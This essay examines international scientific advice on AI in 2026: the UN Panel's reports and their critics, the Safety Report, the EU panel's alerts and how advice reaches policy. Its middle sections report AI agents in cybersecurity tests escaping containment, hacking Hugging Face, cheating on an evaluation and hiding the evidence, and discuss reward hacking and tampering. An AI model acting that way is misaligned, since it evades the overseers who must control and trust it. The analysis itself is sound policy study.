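A week after the release, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism on this point, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026). They noted that the Panel named its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money came originally from the technology industry. However, the Panel did not publish the amounts, the conditions or the share given in kind, and its report did not include the members' declarations of interest. They argued that the public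 therefore had no way to check whether anyone had captured the Panel, though they did not claim that anyone had.

The resolution partly explains the second omission, because it requires financial contributions to be public but not members' disclosures. Tucker and colleagues describe how three other bodies handle disclosures. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of individual declarations, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the climate panel has a committee that reviews confidential forms. For AI, Tucker and colleagues prefer a public database, along with a standing committee that could exclude members from topics on which they have a conflict. Publishing the forms would take little effort and would also have provided evidence for or against Ukraine's objection.

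The funding is a weaker reason for suspicion. Three governments that compete in AI and one foundation have no obvious shared agenda, and the resolution would have allowed AI companies to donate too. The greater problem is that the Panel depends on these donors. The secretariat wrote that the Panel could not have done its work without them, although the resolution had asked the UN to support it from existing resources. If one stopped giving, the Panel might have to cut meetings or staff. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions so that no government's money pays for a particular report.

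They also object that the Panel criticises companies for testing their own products and then relies on company evidence. This objection is fair in places. The passage on cyberattacks depends heavily on Anthropic's account of its Mythos model, although Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported its own results from using such models. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Safety Report marks company sources with an asterisk, and the UN Panel could easily do the same.

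They also complain, less convincingly, that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the harms of existing systems much more thinly. The executive summary and the co-chairs' statements do give that impression, but two of the seven domains concern human rights, democracy, culture and children, and the report discusses surveillance, discrimination and sexual deepfakes at some length. The stronger form of the complaint is that the Panel never explained how it ranked its topics.

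Dignum, one of the critics, served on the UN advisory body that recommended the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. The website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article disclosed both facts, and the critics want roughly the same kind of disclosure from the Panel.

### Comparison with the Safety Report

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | British commission after the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
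| Choice of experts | The chair picks the writers; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Final wording | The chair decides | Members reach broad agreement |
| Scope | Mainly risks from the most capable AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| First publication | Six months after the summit | Less than five months after the appointments |
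| Review before publication | Outside specialists, civil society and companies | None mentioned for the Preliminary Report |

The UN Panel was designed to have a broader scope than the Safety Report. It covers farming, education, culture and the environment, and it discusses benefits, which the second Safety Report mentions but does not assess. This is close to the division of labour that Pouget and Dennis recommended, except that they envisaged much more government involvement in the UN assessment.

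The panel also has a stronger claim to legitimacy than the Safety Report. Anyone could apply, 117 governments voted for the chosen members, and many of those members come from countries that had no writer on the Safety Report. But the governments were voting on the members, not their findings, so a negotiator who dislikes a conclusion can still point out that no government agreed to it, as with the Safety Report.

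The UN Panel and the Safety Report work at similar speeds. The Safety Report also published an interim version within months, and has issued updates between annual editions. The Panel's calendar is less flexible because its annual report has to be ready for the Dialogue, but it can issue briefs outside that schedule.

The Safety Report covers its subjects in more depth than the UN Panel's Preliminary Report. It has paid staff, dedicated writers and several rounds of review, while the Panel had 40 unpaid members covering seven domains in three months. The Preliminary Report has 58 pages, including nine of references, and gives many topics only a bullet point. The Panel's first full report may change this comparison.

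Economic effects are an exception. The Safety Report's summary says little about jobs except that economists disagree, while the UN Panel shows how widely they disagree. Cautious forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity below 1% over ten years, but in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The Panel also reports a survey in which the median economist expected AI to add about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030.

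Having two assessments can waste effort, since both bodies want time from the few people who know this research well. But the assessments can also catch each other's mistakes. The UN Panel's range put the Safety Report's projection for software tasks at the slow end of the evidence, which gave any government that had planned around that projection a reason to reconsider.

This kind of checking works only if the two bodies reach their conclusions independently, and on the most serious risks they do so only in part. Bengio leads both. The UN Panel cites the 2026 Safety Report in at least seven places, including for the evidence dilemma and its conclusion that safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. A minister who finds the same warning in both documents may think two groups of experts have confirmed it, when the UN Panel was citing the Safety Report.

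Duplication is therefore the smaller problem. The UN Panel could openly cite the Safety Report on the technical risks of advanced AI and spend more of its time on benefits, labour and conditions in poorer countries, where no other body has its range of members. On one or two disputed questions, such as loss of control, it could instead ask members who had no role in the Safety Report to review the original studies. If they reached the same conclusions as the report, that would be some independent evidence for them.

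The US government supports neither the Panel nor the Safety Report. It declined to back the second Safety Report nine days before it voted against the Panel's members, though American researchers contribute to both. China voted for the Panel and has two nationals on it, so the UN process may be more useful than the Safety Report for reaching officials in Beijing.

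## Rapid advice after an incident

The UN Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and five days later OpenAI said that AI agents it was testing were responsible. If the Panel published only annual reports, governments would have to wait ten months for its view of the incident.

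AI systems can change a lot in that time. The table applies the July report's estimate that the length of task they can complete doubles every four to seven months. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, although Le Poidevin, who covered the report for Reuters, described the trend as growth in the complexity of tasks.

| Interval | Growth if doubling takes seven months | Growth if doubling takes four months |
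|---|---|---|
| 12 months, between annual reports | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 10 months, from July 2026 to May 2027 | 2.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 67 days, from the disclosure to the Panel's brief | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

An incident can also reveal behaviour that researchers had previously seen mainly in laboratories, and governments cannot predict from trend lines when that will happen. The Panel can respond with a thematic brief, much as the Safety Report's team can with a Key Update.

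### How long the evidence took

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing the individual steps.

OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and claimed responsibility on 21 July.

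An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has the same date. An official could have learned from its short AI-generated summary that something unusual had happened, but not why or whether it could happen again. Everyone outside OpenAI had to wait for the company to explain those points. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

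In the report, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. METR, an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation the same month. The UN Panel released its brief on 21 September.

The Panel finished its brief 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It had no detailed account to assess for the first 41 days, and then took 26 days to complete the brief. Faster access to the evidence could therefore have saved more time than faster drafting.

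The delay had one benefit, because the early reports changed. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach records that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and explained that some other incidents were separate. Advisers who published in the first week might have treated all the incidents as one event. Dubach does not consider such corrections a failure of public reporting, as long as organisations date them and do not change their claims silently.

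### What the Panel concluded

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its page. METR reached its own judgement, but much of what it assessed took place inside OpenAI. The Panel was therefore combining other people's findings about events that few outsiders could examine directly.

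Its central idea is that AI systems can fail in two ways. A system may make a mistake, such as miscounting, because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request. Such mistakes tend to become rarer as systems improve. A capable system may also consistently pursue a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, which researchers call misalignment. Better planning makes this problem worse. For example, a system that cheats on a test may cheat more skilfully after an upgrade.

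Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel's brief, which treats the breach as a documented example of misalignment. The agents set out to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal their developers had not assigned. The Panel also found that several protections had failed at once, including network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It explains that training can produce such behaviour through reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the scorer intended, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring itself.

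The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's brief separates what the incident shows from what could happen in the future. The first part covers the breach, the concealment and the failed protections. The second covers how the same mechanisms might cause more serious harm in agents that are more capable and harder to monitor.

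The Panel's main conclusion is that people's success in stopping this incident does not show that they will keep control of more capable agents. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, or give a probability or date for one, but it refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

This reasoning is sound, but its conclusion is modest. One breach is enough to show that the protections around these agents were unreliable, while no single successful shutdown could show that future shutdowns will work. No one can calculate from one incident how often agents behave this way. These agents were in cybersecurity tests, where finding a way into systems is often part of the task, so they may be a poor guide to how an agent that books travel or processes invoices would behave.

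A less prominent finding may be more useful to governments. The Panel points out that a failure at one company can spread to others, including abroad, and that no single company or government sees enough incidents to spot every new pattern. This supports pooling incident reports, whichever explanation of the breach turns out to be right.

### From options to demands

The brief reviews practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and presents them as options for decision-makers. It makes no recommendations, in keeping with the rule of policy relevance without prescription. The press release was worded less carefully, and quotes Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

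News reports then made the message stronger. UN News, in an article republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), attributed Lu's view to the Panel, saying it had "called" for safeguards to change. The press release had suggested that AI safety might now concern the shared security of countries and not only the way companies are run. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned this into a statement that AI safety must no longer be treated merely as a corporate matter. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, said the Panel wanted governments to introduce protections without waiting for scientists to explain such incidents.

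The Panel should apply the same rule to its publicity as to the brief, since far more people will read the publicity. It can't control every headline, but it does control its press releases. Members can report that safeguards are improving more slowly than capabilities without telling anyone what to do. When they say that "we need" new safeguards, they assume that lower risk is worth the burden. Most governments would probably agree, but the rule leaves it to them to decide how much burden to accept. The press release also includes the sweeping judgement that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which several outlets quoted as a finding.

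Some critics want the Panel to be bolder. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, objected that the July report gave a politically neutral account of a technology owned by a handful of billionaires. It called the report a "citation collage" and compared its authors' detachment to Pontius Pilate's. If the Panel took this advice, it would probably lose the support of some governments that now accept it because it does not recommend policies.

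### Misalignment or corporate negligence

The most detailed criticism of the brief came two weeks after its release, from three researchers who had already questioned the Panel's independence in July. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief, and why it treated the breach as a problem of AI agents rather than a company's familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when developers give agents a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce the rules weakly.

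The critics have a point about responsibility, and the Panel partly concedes it. Its press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "default interpretation" of the incident, and the brief attributes the agents' behaviour to corporate choices about training, testing and deployment. But the critics' account of how the shortcuts arose is close to what many researchers mean by misalignment. A company can be negligent and also have trained agents that pursue the wrong goal. If OpenAI had secured its network better but changed nothing else, the agents might have done less damage while still trying to cheat.

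Researchers could help to separate the two explanations by testing the same agents in a properly isolated copy of the test, with a legitimate way to succeed and clear, enforced prohibitions. If the cheating nearly disappeared, the test conditions would be mostly to blame. If it continued, the problem would lie more in how OpenAI had trained the agents. Neither result would excuse the company, but regulators would need a different remedy in each case.

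Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But the Panel also describes agents that, to benefit their group, "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward, and compares passages in the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. The critics argue that such text shows only what a model produces as plausible writing in a given context, and should not be read as a record of intentions.

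This is probably the critics' strongest point about the quality of the evidence. An agent's actions leave traces that investigators can check, while its written reasons may not reflect what produced the actions. The brief would have been clearer if it had separated the two kinds of evidence. But the critics go too far in treating it as settled that such systems have no intentions of any kind, because researchers and philosophers still dispute what would count as an intention. The Panel's warning does not depend on the answer, because if agents keep finding ways around restrictions, they can do much the same harm whether or not they mean to.

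The critics also complain about remedies. They think existing corporate liability already gives governments grounds to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. The Panel does discuss liability and insurance, but notes that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one company to pay. Those difficulties are real, but technical safeguards have comparable ones, and the brief gives the safeguards much more space. An advisory body can influence a decision by giving some options more space than others, even when it labels every item as an option.

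The choice of subject might also be suspected of reflecting the concerns of Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, because loss of control is the risk most closely associated with him. The breach was important enough to justify a brief whoever led the Panel, but the suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the Panel published its criteria for choosing subjects.

### The EU panel's qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel has a much narrower task, but its warnings can lead to legal action. It advises the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* names Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific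 adviser.

Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* gives the full list of the EU panel's members and reports a limit of three per nationality. The members include Miles Brundage, who led the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, and Bengio, who also leads the UN Panel and the Safety Report. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. The EU is stricter on both points than the UN, whose panel has four members from large technology companies.

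The EU panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), it may send one if it has reason to suspect either of two things. One is that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the whole Union. The other is that a model meets the Act's conditions for posing systemic risk, which bring extra duties for its developer. European Union law requires every alert to contain at least:

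- a point of contact at the company that provides the model;
- a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.

The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members to support an alert. With 60 members, an alert could go out with 31 in favour and 29 opposed. The standard of "reason to suspect" also suits an emergency, because the experts only have to show that the Commission has good grounds to look into a model, not that the model is dangerous. A false alarm would lead to an inquiry rather than a ban.

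The Commission may then investigate, after informing the board that represents the member states. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. If it has serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, it can require new safeguards or order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A company that refuses access or ignores an order risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. But the Commission is not obliged to act, and the unit that oversees the most advanced models has 37 officials, so it may be unable to pursue every warning.

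This system would have been little help in July. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI claimed responsibility. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research and development before release, and one of the models involved in the breach was unreleased. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the rules cover a model's life cycle, so the Commission may take a broader view.

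The Act could shorten the wait for evidence in later incidents, because the EU panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf. The UN Panel has to rely on what companies publish or agree to share.

It is unclear whether the EU panel has sent any alert. Article 90 does not require anyone to announce one. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, but does not mention an alert as the reason. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Virkkunen has said that the Commission draws on the panel's recommendations, so the experts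 seem to have some influence through ordinary advice.

Secrecy makes sense while officials are investigating, since an early announcement could harm a company that has done nothing wrong or draw attention to a weakness. But if alerts stay secret indefinitely, outsiders can't judge whether the panel warns too often or too late. The Commission could publish the number of alerts each year and release each one after closing the case.

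### What review would cost

Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the Panel's annual reports. The Panel issued its first thematic brief as an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when world leaders gathered at the UN. The press release also shows signs of haste, as Lu's quotation contains the same sentence twice. Both Common Dreams and the Hindustan Times reprinted the repetition, which is harmless but shows how quickly unchecked text can spread.

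The Covid-19 pandemic produced a more serious example. In May 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) was running Solidarity, an international trial of possible treatments, including the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a study, apparently based on the records of 96,000 patients, that linked the drug to more deaths. The trial's leaders met the next day and paused the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial.

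Other researchers soon noticed figures in the study that did not make sense. Surgisphere, the small American company that had supplied the data, would not give independent auditors full access. On 3 June WHO resumed the hydroxychloroquine part of the trial after its safety committee checked the trial's death figures. A day later, three of the study's four authors retracted it. WHO dropped the drug later that month, when better evidence showed it did not save lives.

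WHO's decision to pause was reasonable given what it knew, and easy to reverse. Peer review had not protected WHO, because the journal's reviewers had not seen the underlying records. It helped that WHO had its own data to check. The UN Panel has no such data, so if OpenAI's account of the breach was wrong in an important way, METR's investigation would be the main safeguard. For this kind of advice, access to the evidence may matter more than another round of comments on the draft.

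Outside comments would still have been useful. Reviewers could have questioned the passages on agents' motives and the limited space given to liability before the brief was published, instead of in an opinion article afterwards. The climate panel allows as little as four weeks for reviewing its technical papers. With a four-week review, the UN Panel's brief would have appeared on 19 October, about seven months before the next Global Dialogue. At the rates the Panel gives, the length of task AI systems can complete would have grown by only 10% to 17% in those four weeks.

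The pace of AI was therefore a weak reason to skip outside review. The General Assembly's calendar was a stronger one, since a brief published in October would have come too late for the leaders it was meant to inform. The Panel could have met that deadline and still allowed time for review by releasing a short factual account in September and its interpretation a month later. Instead, it has promised to post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. This is good practice, but a minister's adviser who read the brief in September is unlikely to check for changes, so the Panel should also send important corrections directly to governments.

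## How advice enters international decisions on AI

A brief can reach world leaders at the right time and still not affect what they do. In a 1979 article, the American sociologist Carol Weiss described several ways officials use research, and later writers usually reduce these to three. Advice may change a decision. It may change how officials think about a problem, which can affect their decisions years later. Or it may justify a decision they have already made.

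Research can change a decision, change how officials think, or justify a position someone already holds. Suppose researchers report that AI models behave better when they recognise a test. A regulator might then drop a plan to accept developers' test results as proof of safety. Officials might start to ask whether a model could have recognised its test. A minister who has always wanted strict rules might quote the finding in a speech.

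Weiss thought that research probably reaches policy most often by changing how people think. This use is also the hardest to trace, because people absorb ideas without remembering where they came from. She also noticed that some officials cite ongoing research as a reason to delay a decision, regardless of what the research may find. If a panel reports every year, officials could always cite its next report as a reason to wait.

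Timing helps distinguish these uses. A government that held a position before the advice appeared did not get it from the advice. If its position changed afterwards, something else may have changed it, and in July 2026 the breach at Hugging Face was an obvious possible cause. A borrowed definition, number or set of categories is therefore better evidence of influence than a speech that expresses the same general concern.

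### When environmental assessments had influence

Most of the careful research on this question comes from environmental policy. In *Global Environmental Assessments*, Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006) compared cases that included climate change, biosafety, long-lasting chemical pollutants and planning for sea-level rise in Maine and Hawaii. They found that an assessment's influence depended on its relevance, credibility and legitimacy, which Cash and colleagues also describe. In an earlier paper, *Information as Influence*, Clark, Mitchell and colleagues distinguish an assessment's possible effects on thoughts, decisions and behaviour.

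The book's editors also came to see an assessment more as a process than as a document. Officials who help frame the questions and discuss the drafts are more likely to trust the answers and know how to use them, so an assessment can have much of its effect before publication. The UN Panel gave up most of this advantage by writing its first report without governments.

Politicians may not pay much attention to a scientific finding until years after it is published, as happened in climate science. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in its first report, in 1990, so a change in the estimate can't explain why politicians had begun to pay far more attention in the meantime. Their attention grew especially after the hot, dry American summer of 1988, when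 the climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming had begun. But without the earlier research, politicians who wanted to understand the heat would have had little to consult.

Studies like these compare a modest number of cases in hindsight, so they can show which conditions tended to accompany influence, but not how much influence a new panel is likely to have.

### The Geneva Dialogue

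In principle, the UN Panel can reach governments directly through the Global Dialogue. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Rebecca Finlay (2026) writes that the Panel builds the evidence and the Dialogue is the mechanism for turning it into direction for policymakers. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and co-led the Dialogue's session on safety.

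At the launch of the Preliminary Report, Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" and urged governments not to wait, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. He had been working towards international governance of AI since at least 2023, so the report mostly strengthened a case he was already making. This is a respectable use of evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence changed anything.

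Many delegations probably also arrived with settled positions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months of consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The Panel had not yet published its report, so the report cannot have caused either preference.

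Most of the world's governments attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, though accounts of the numbers differ. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

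Governments disagreed about what AI governance is for. Legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted to ground AI in human rights law. The scholars thought access to technology was the one common theme that could produce commitments. The EU also asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline, while a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

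The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
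- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first two points resemble the Panel's argument that access to chatbots will not close the gap between countries. Governments had asked for capacity-building before the Panel reported, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Clearer evidence comes from a United Nations transcript, in which one speaker at the Dialogue credited the Panel with concluding that concrete steps to close the gap exist, but that each requires sustained investment in governments' capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI. The speaker's wording closely follows UN News' account of the report. The speaker cited the Panel to support spending that many governments already wanted, and mistakenly called the preliminary document its "final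 report".

The Panel may have had more effect on what people thought the UN should discuss. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of policy experts later that month, without naming the speakers. Some participants said the report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. They also saw growing agreement across international forums about the main risks of AI, which they attributed partly to the UN Panel and the Safety Report. Others found the Dialogue abstract and saw no clear way forward. These impressions come from a small group, but they are the best available evidence that the Panel's first report changed anyone's thinking.

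### The General Assembly in September

Two months later, far more leaders talked about AI at the UN General Assembly. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned it in their 2026 speeches, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Those 135 countries are 70% of the UN's members. *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, a report on the news aggregator Head Topics, described these mentions as 135 leaders having "raised concerns", which is a stronger claim.

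When Goldberg asked what had prompted a special summit on AI safety in Barbados that November, Gill pointed to incidents in which AI models had broken into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. The dates also suggest that incidents mattered more than the Panel's advice. Leaders had had two months to hear about the breach by the time they gathered, but the Panel released its brief on loss of control that same week, on 21 September, when many of them had probably already decided what to say.

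Warnings from AI companies are another possible cause. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September for slower AI development. A speechwriter may well have found their warning more striking than a scientific brief because it came from people building the technology.

An evaluator could look for the Panel's effect by comparing leaders' speeches from before and after the brief appeared. It would be useful evidence if a later speech made one of the brief's more distinctive points, such as the argument that stopping one incident does not show that people could stop the next. A general remark about rogue AI would be weaker evidence, because the speaker could have got it from a newspaper.

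Science shaped how officials described the incidents. Gill, a UN official, spoke of models whose actions were not aligned with human goals. Researchers had used this vocabulary for years before the Panel existed, so it shows the influence of the field as a whole rather than the Panel in particular.

Two political appeals also appeared in the autumn. Norway and Finland called for control of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed their call by November. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported French President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Security. News reports on the appeals focus on who signed them, so it is unclear whether the Panel's evidence persuaded any signatories.

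### Bridgetown and the proposed framework

The UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Panel held its second meeting alongside the summit. This gave scientists a chance to talk to ministers as well as send them a document. The summit had two round tables, one on managing risks and the other on access, language and culture. The organisers left military AI off the agenda.

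Guterres used his speech to ask governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His remarks and Gill's interview suggest that it would include:

- a shared understanding of emerging risks, and common terms for them;
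- safety tests whose results governments can compare;
- the exchange of information about serious incidents and near misses;
- more capacity in each country to test AI in local conditions;
- independent checks on advanced models.

Gill described the framework, which would not be a treaty, as a set of common features that countries with different rules could share. He also suggested it could cover, for instance through insurance, the risks that remain after countries have taken precautions.

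The deadline may be less firm than it sounds. At the closing press conference, Guterres announced a call from Bridgetown for governments "to begin discussions" on the framework. A government could join some talks before November 2027 and say it had answered the call without agreeing to anything. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the hosts' final declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

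The Panel's influence is easier to see in the content of the proposal than in the decision to hold the summit. Comparable tests would address the weak measurement the Panel described in July, and exchanging incident reports would help with a gap it identified in its September brief. But Guterres had already raised such a framework in his September speech to the Assembly. Researchers and governments had also been discussing common tests for years, so the Panel was at most one source among several.

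UN staff also connect the advice to the proposal, since Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat and helped to organise the summit. This probably made the proposal better informed, but it also means that UN leaders' support for the Panel's ideas is little evidence that governments find them persuasive. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the proposal.

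### The Safety Report in national law

The clearest signs that advice has reached law involve the Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues write that the incident reporting provisions in California's frontier AI law cover four categories of risk and draw on the Safety Report and an expert report on frontier AI produced for the state. California enacted the law in September 2025, almost ten months before the breach at Hugging Face, so the breach cannot have prompted it.

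The effects of the two reports are harder to separate because the Californian experts were writing for the state's own policymakers, who may have learned about the Safety Report mainly through them. If so, the international assessment still had some influence, but local experts had to adapt it to a decision the state was about to make.

Participants in the July meeting also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and guide later work on tracking harms. Such categories affect what officials count. But these three are so general that Chinese drafters could have arrived at them independently. A drafting document that cited the Safety Report would be much better evidence of the report's influence than an anonymous remark.

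If the accounts are right, officials in both examples took from the report what they could use in a text they were already writing. This fits the environmental research, which gives as much weight to an audience's needs as to the quality of the science. Neither example seems to have depended on a summit or a UN meeting, so both suggest that the Panel should pay attention to national legislative calendars as well as the UN's.

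### Agreements without a scientific panel

Several important meetings on AI in 2026 gave neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel a formal role in their decisions. The details below come from Tanner and colleagues for the June and July meetings, from Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* for Delhi, and from Axios and AP reports for September.

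| Meeting or agreement | Outcome | Expert input mentioned in public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, Delhi, February | Declaration endorsed by 88 countries and international organisations, with voluntary measures | The Safety Report served as background |
| G7 summit, Évian, June | Nine declarations, including one on protecting children online | AI executives joined leaders for a working lunch |
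| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization | The event included an academic conference |
| US–China agreement, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents | None |
| White House accord, September | Six technology companies accepted voluntary safety commitments | Outside auditors would check the companies |

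Public accounts can omit private advice. American negotiators may have consulted the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Chinese officials have their own experts. But an expert who answers to one government can do little to reassure the other. If an AI agent from one country broke into a bank in the other, the two governments would need to agree on whether it was an accident or an attack. Investigators whom both trusted could help. The UN Panel has members from both countries, but the published accounts don't mention a role for it in the new channel.

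An auditor can check whether a company follows its safety procedures, but deciding whether those procedures are good enough requires scientific judgement. The White House accord appears to leave most of that judgement to the companies.

Companies also have increasingly direct access to heads of government. The executives at Évian came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms. In July the UN's telecommunications agency helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and senior figures from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Leaders have good reason to listen to the people who know AI systems best, but they also need someone at these meetings who has no product to sell and can challenge a company's account.

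### What governments need in order to use advice

Governments are more likely to use an assessment if they take part in discussions where it matters. In 2025 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that 118 countries, about three in five UN members, were absent from the major discussions on AI governance. Most were in the global South. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a debate on AI. The two counts probably use different definitions, but together they suggest that Geneva reached most of the countries that other forums had left out.

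A country that attends a meeting may still lack people who can act on what they hear. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. An official in a country without such a team could read and accept the Panel's brief on AI agents but have nobody to call if an agent broke into a hospital's records.

The Panel took up this problem in a thematic brief published on 20 November, three days before the Bridgetown summit. The brief's main finding, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, is that countries can build AI capacity in more than one way, without developing the most advanced models themselves. Tools for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits. A country also needs expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the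 ability to evaluate AI, so counting its computers and training courses measures only part of its AI capacity.

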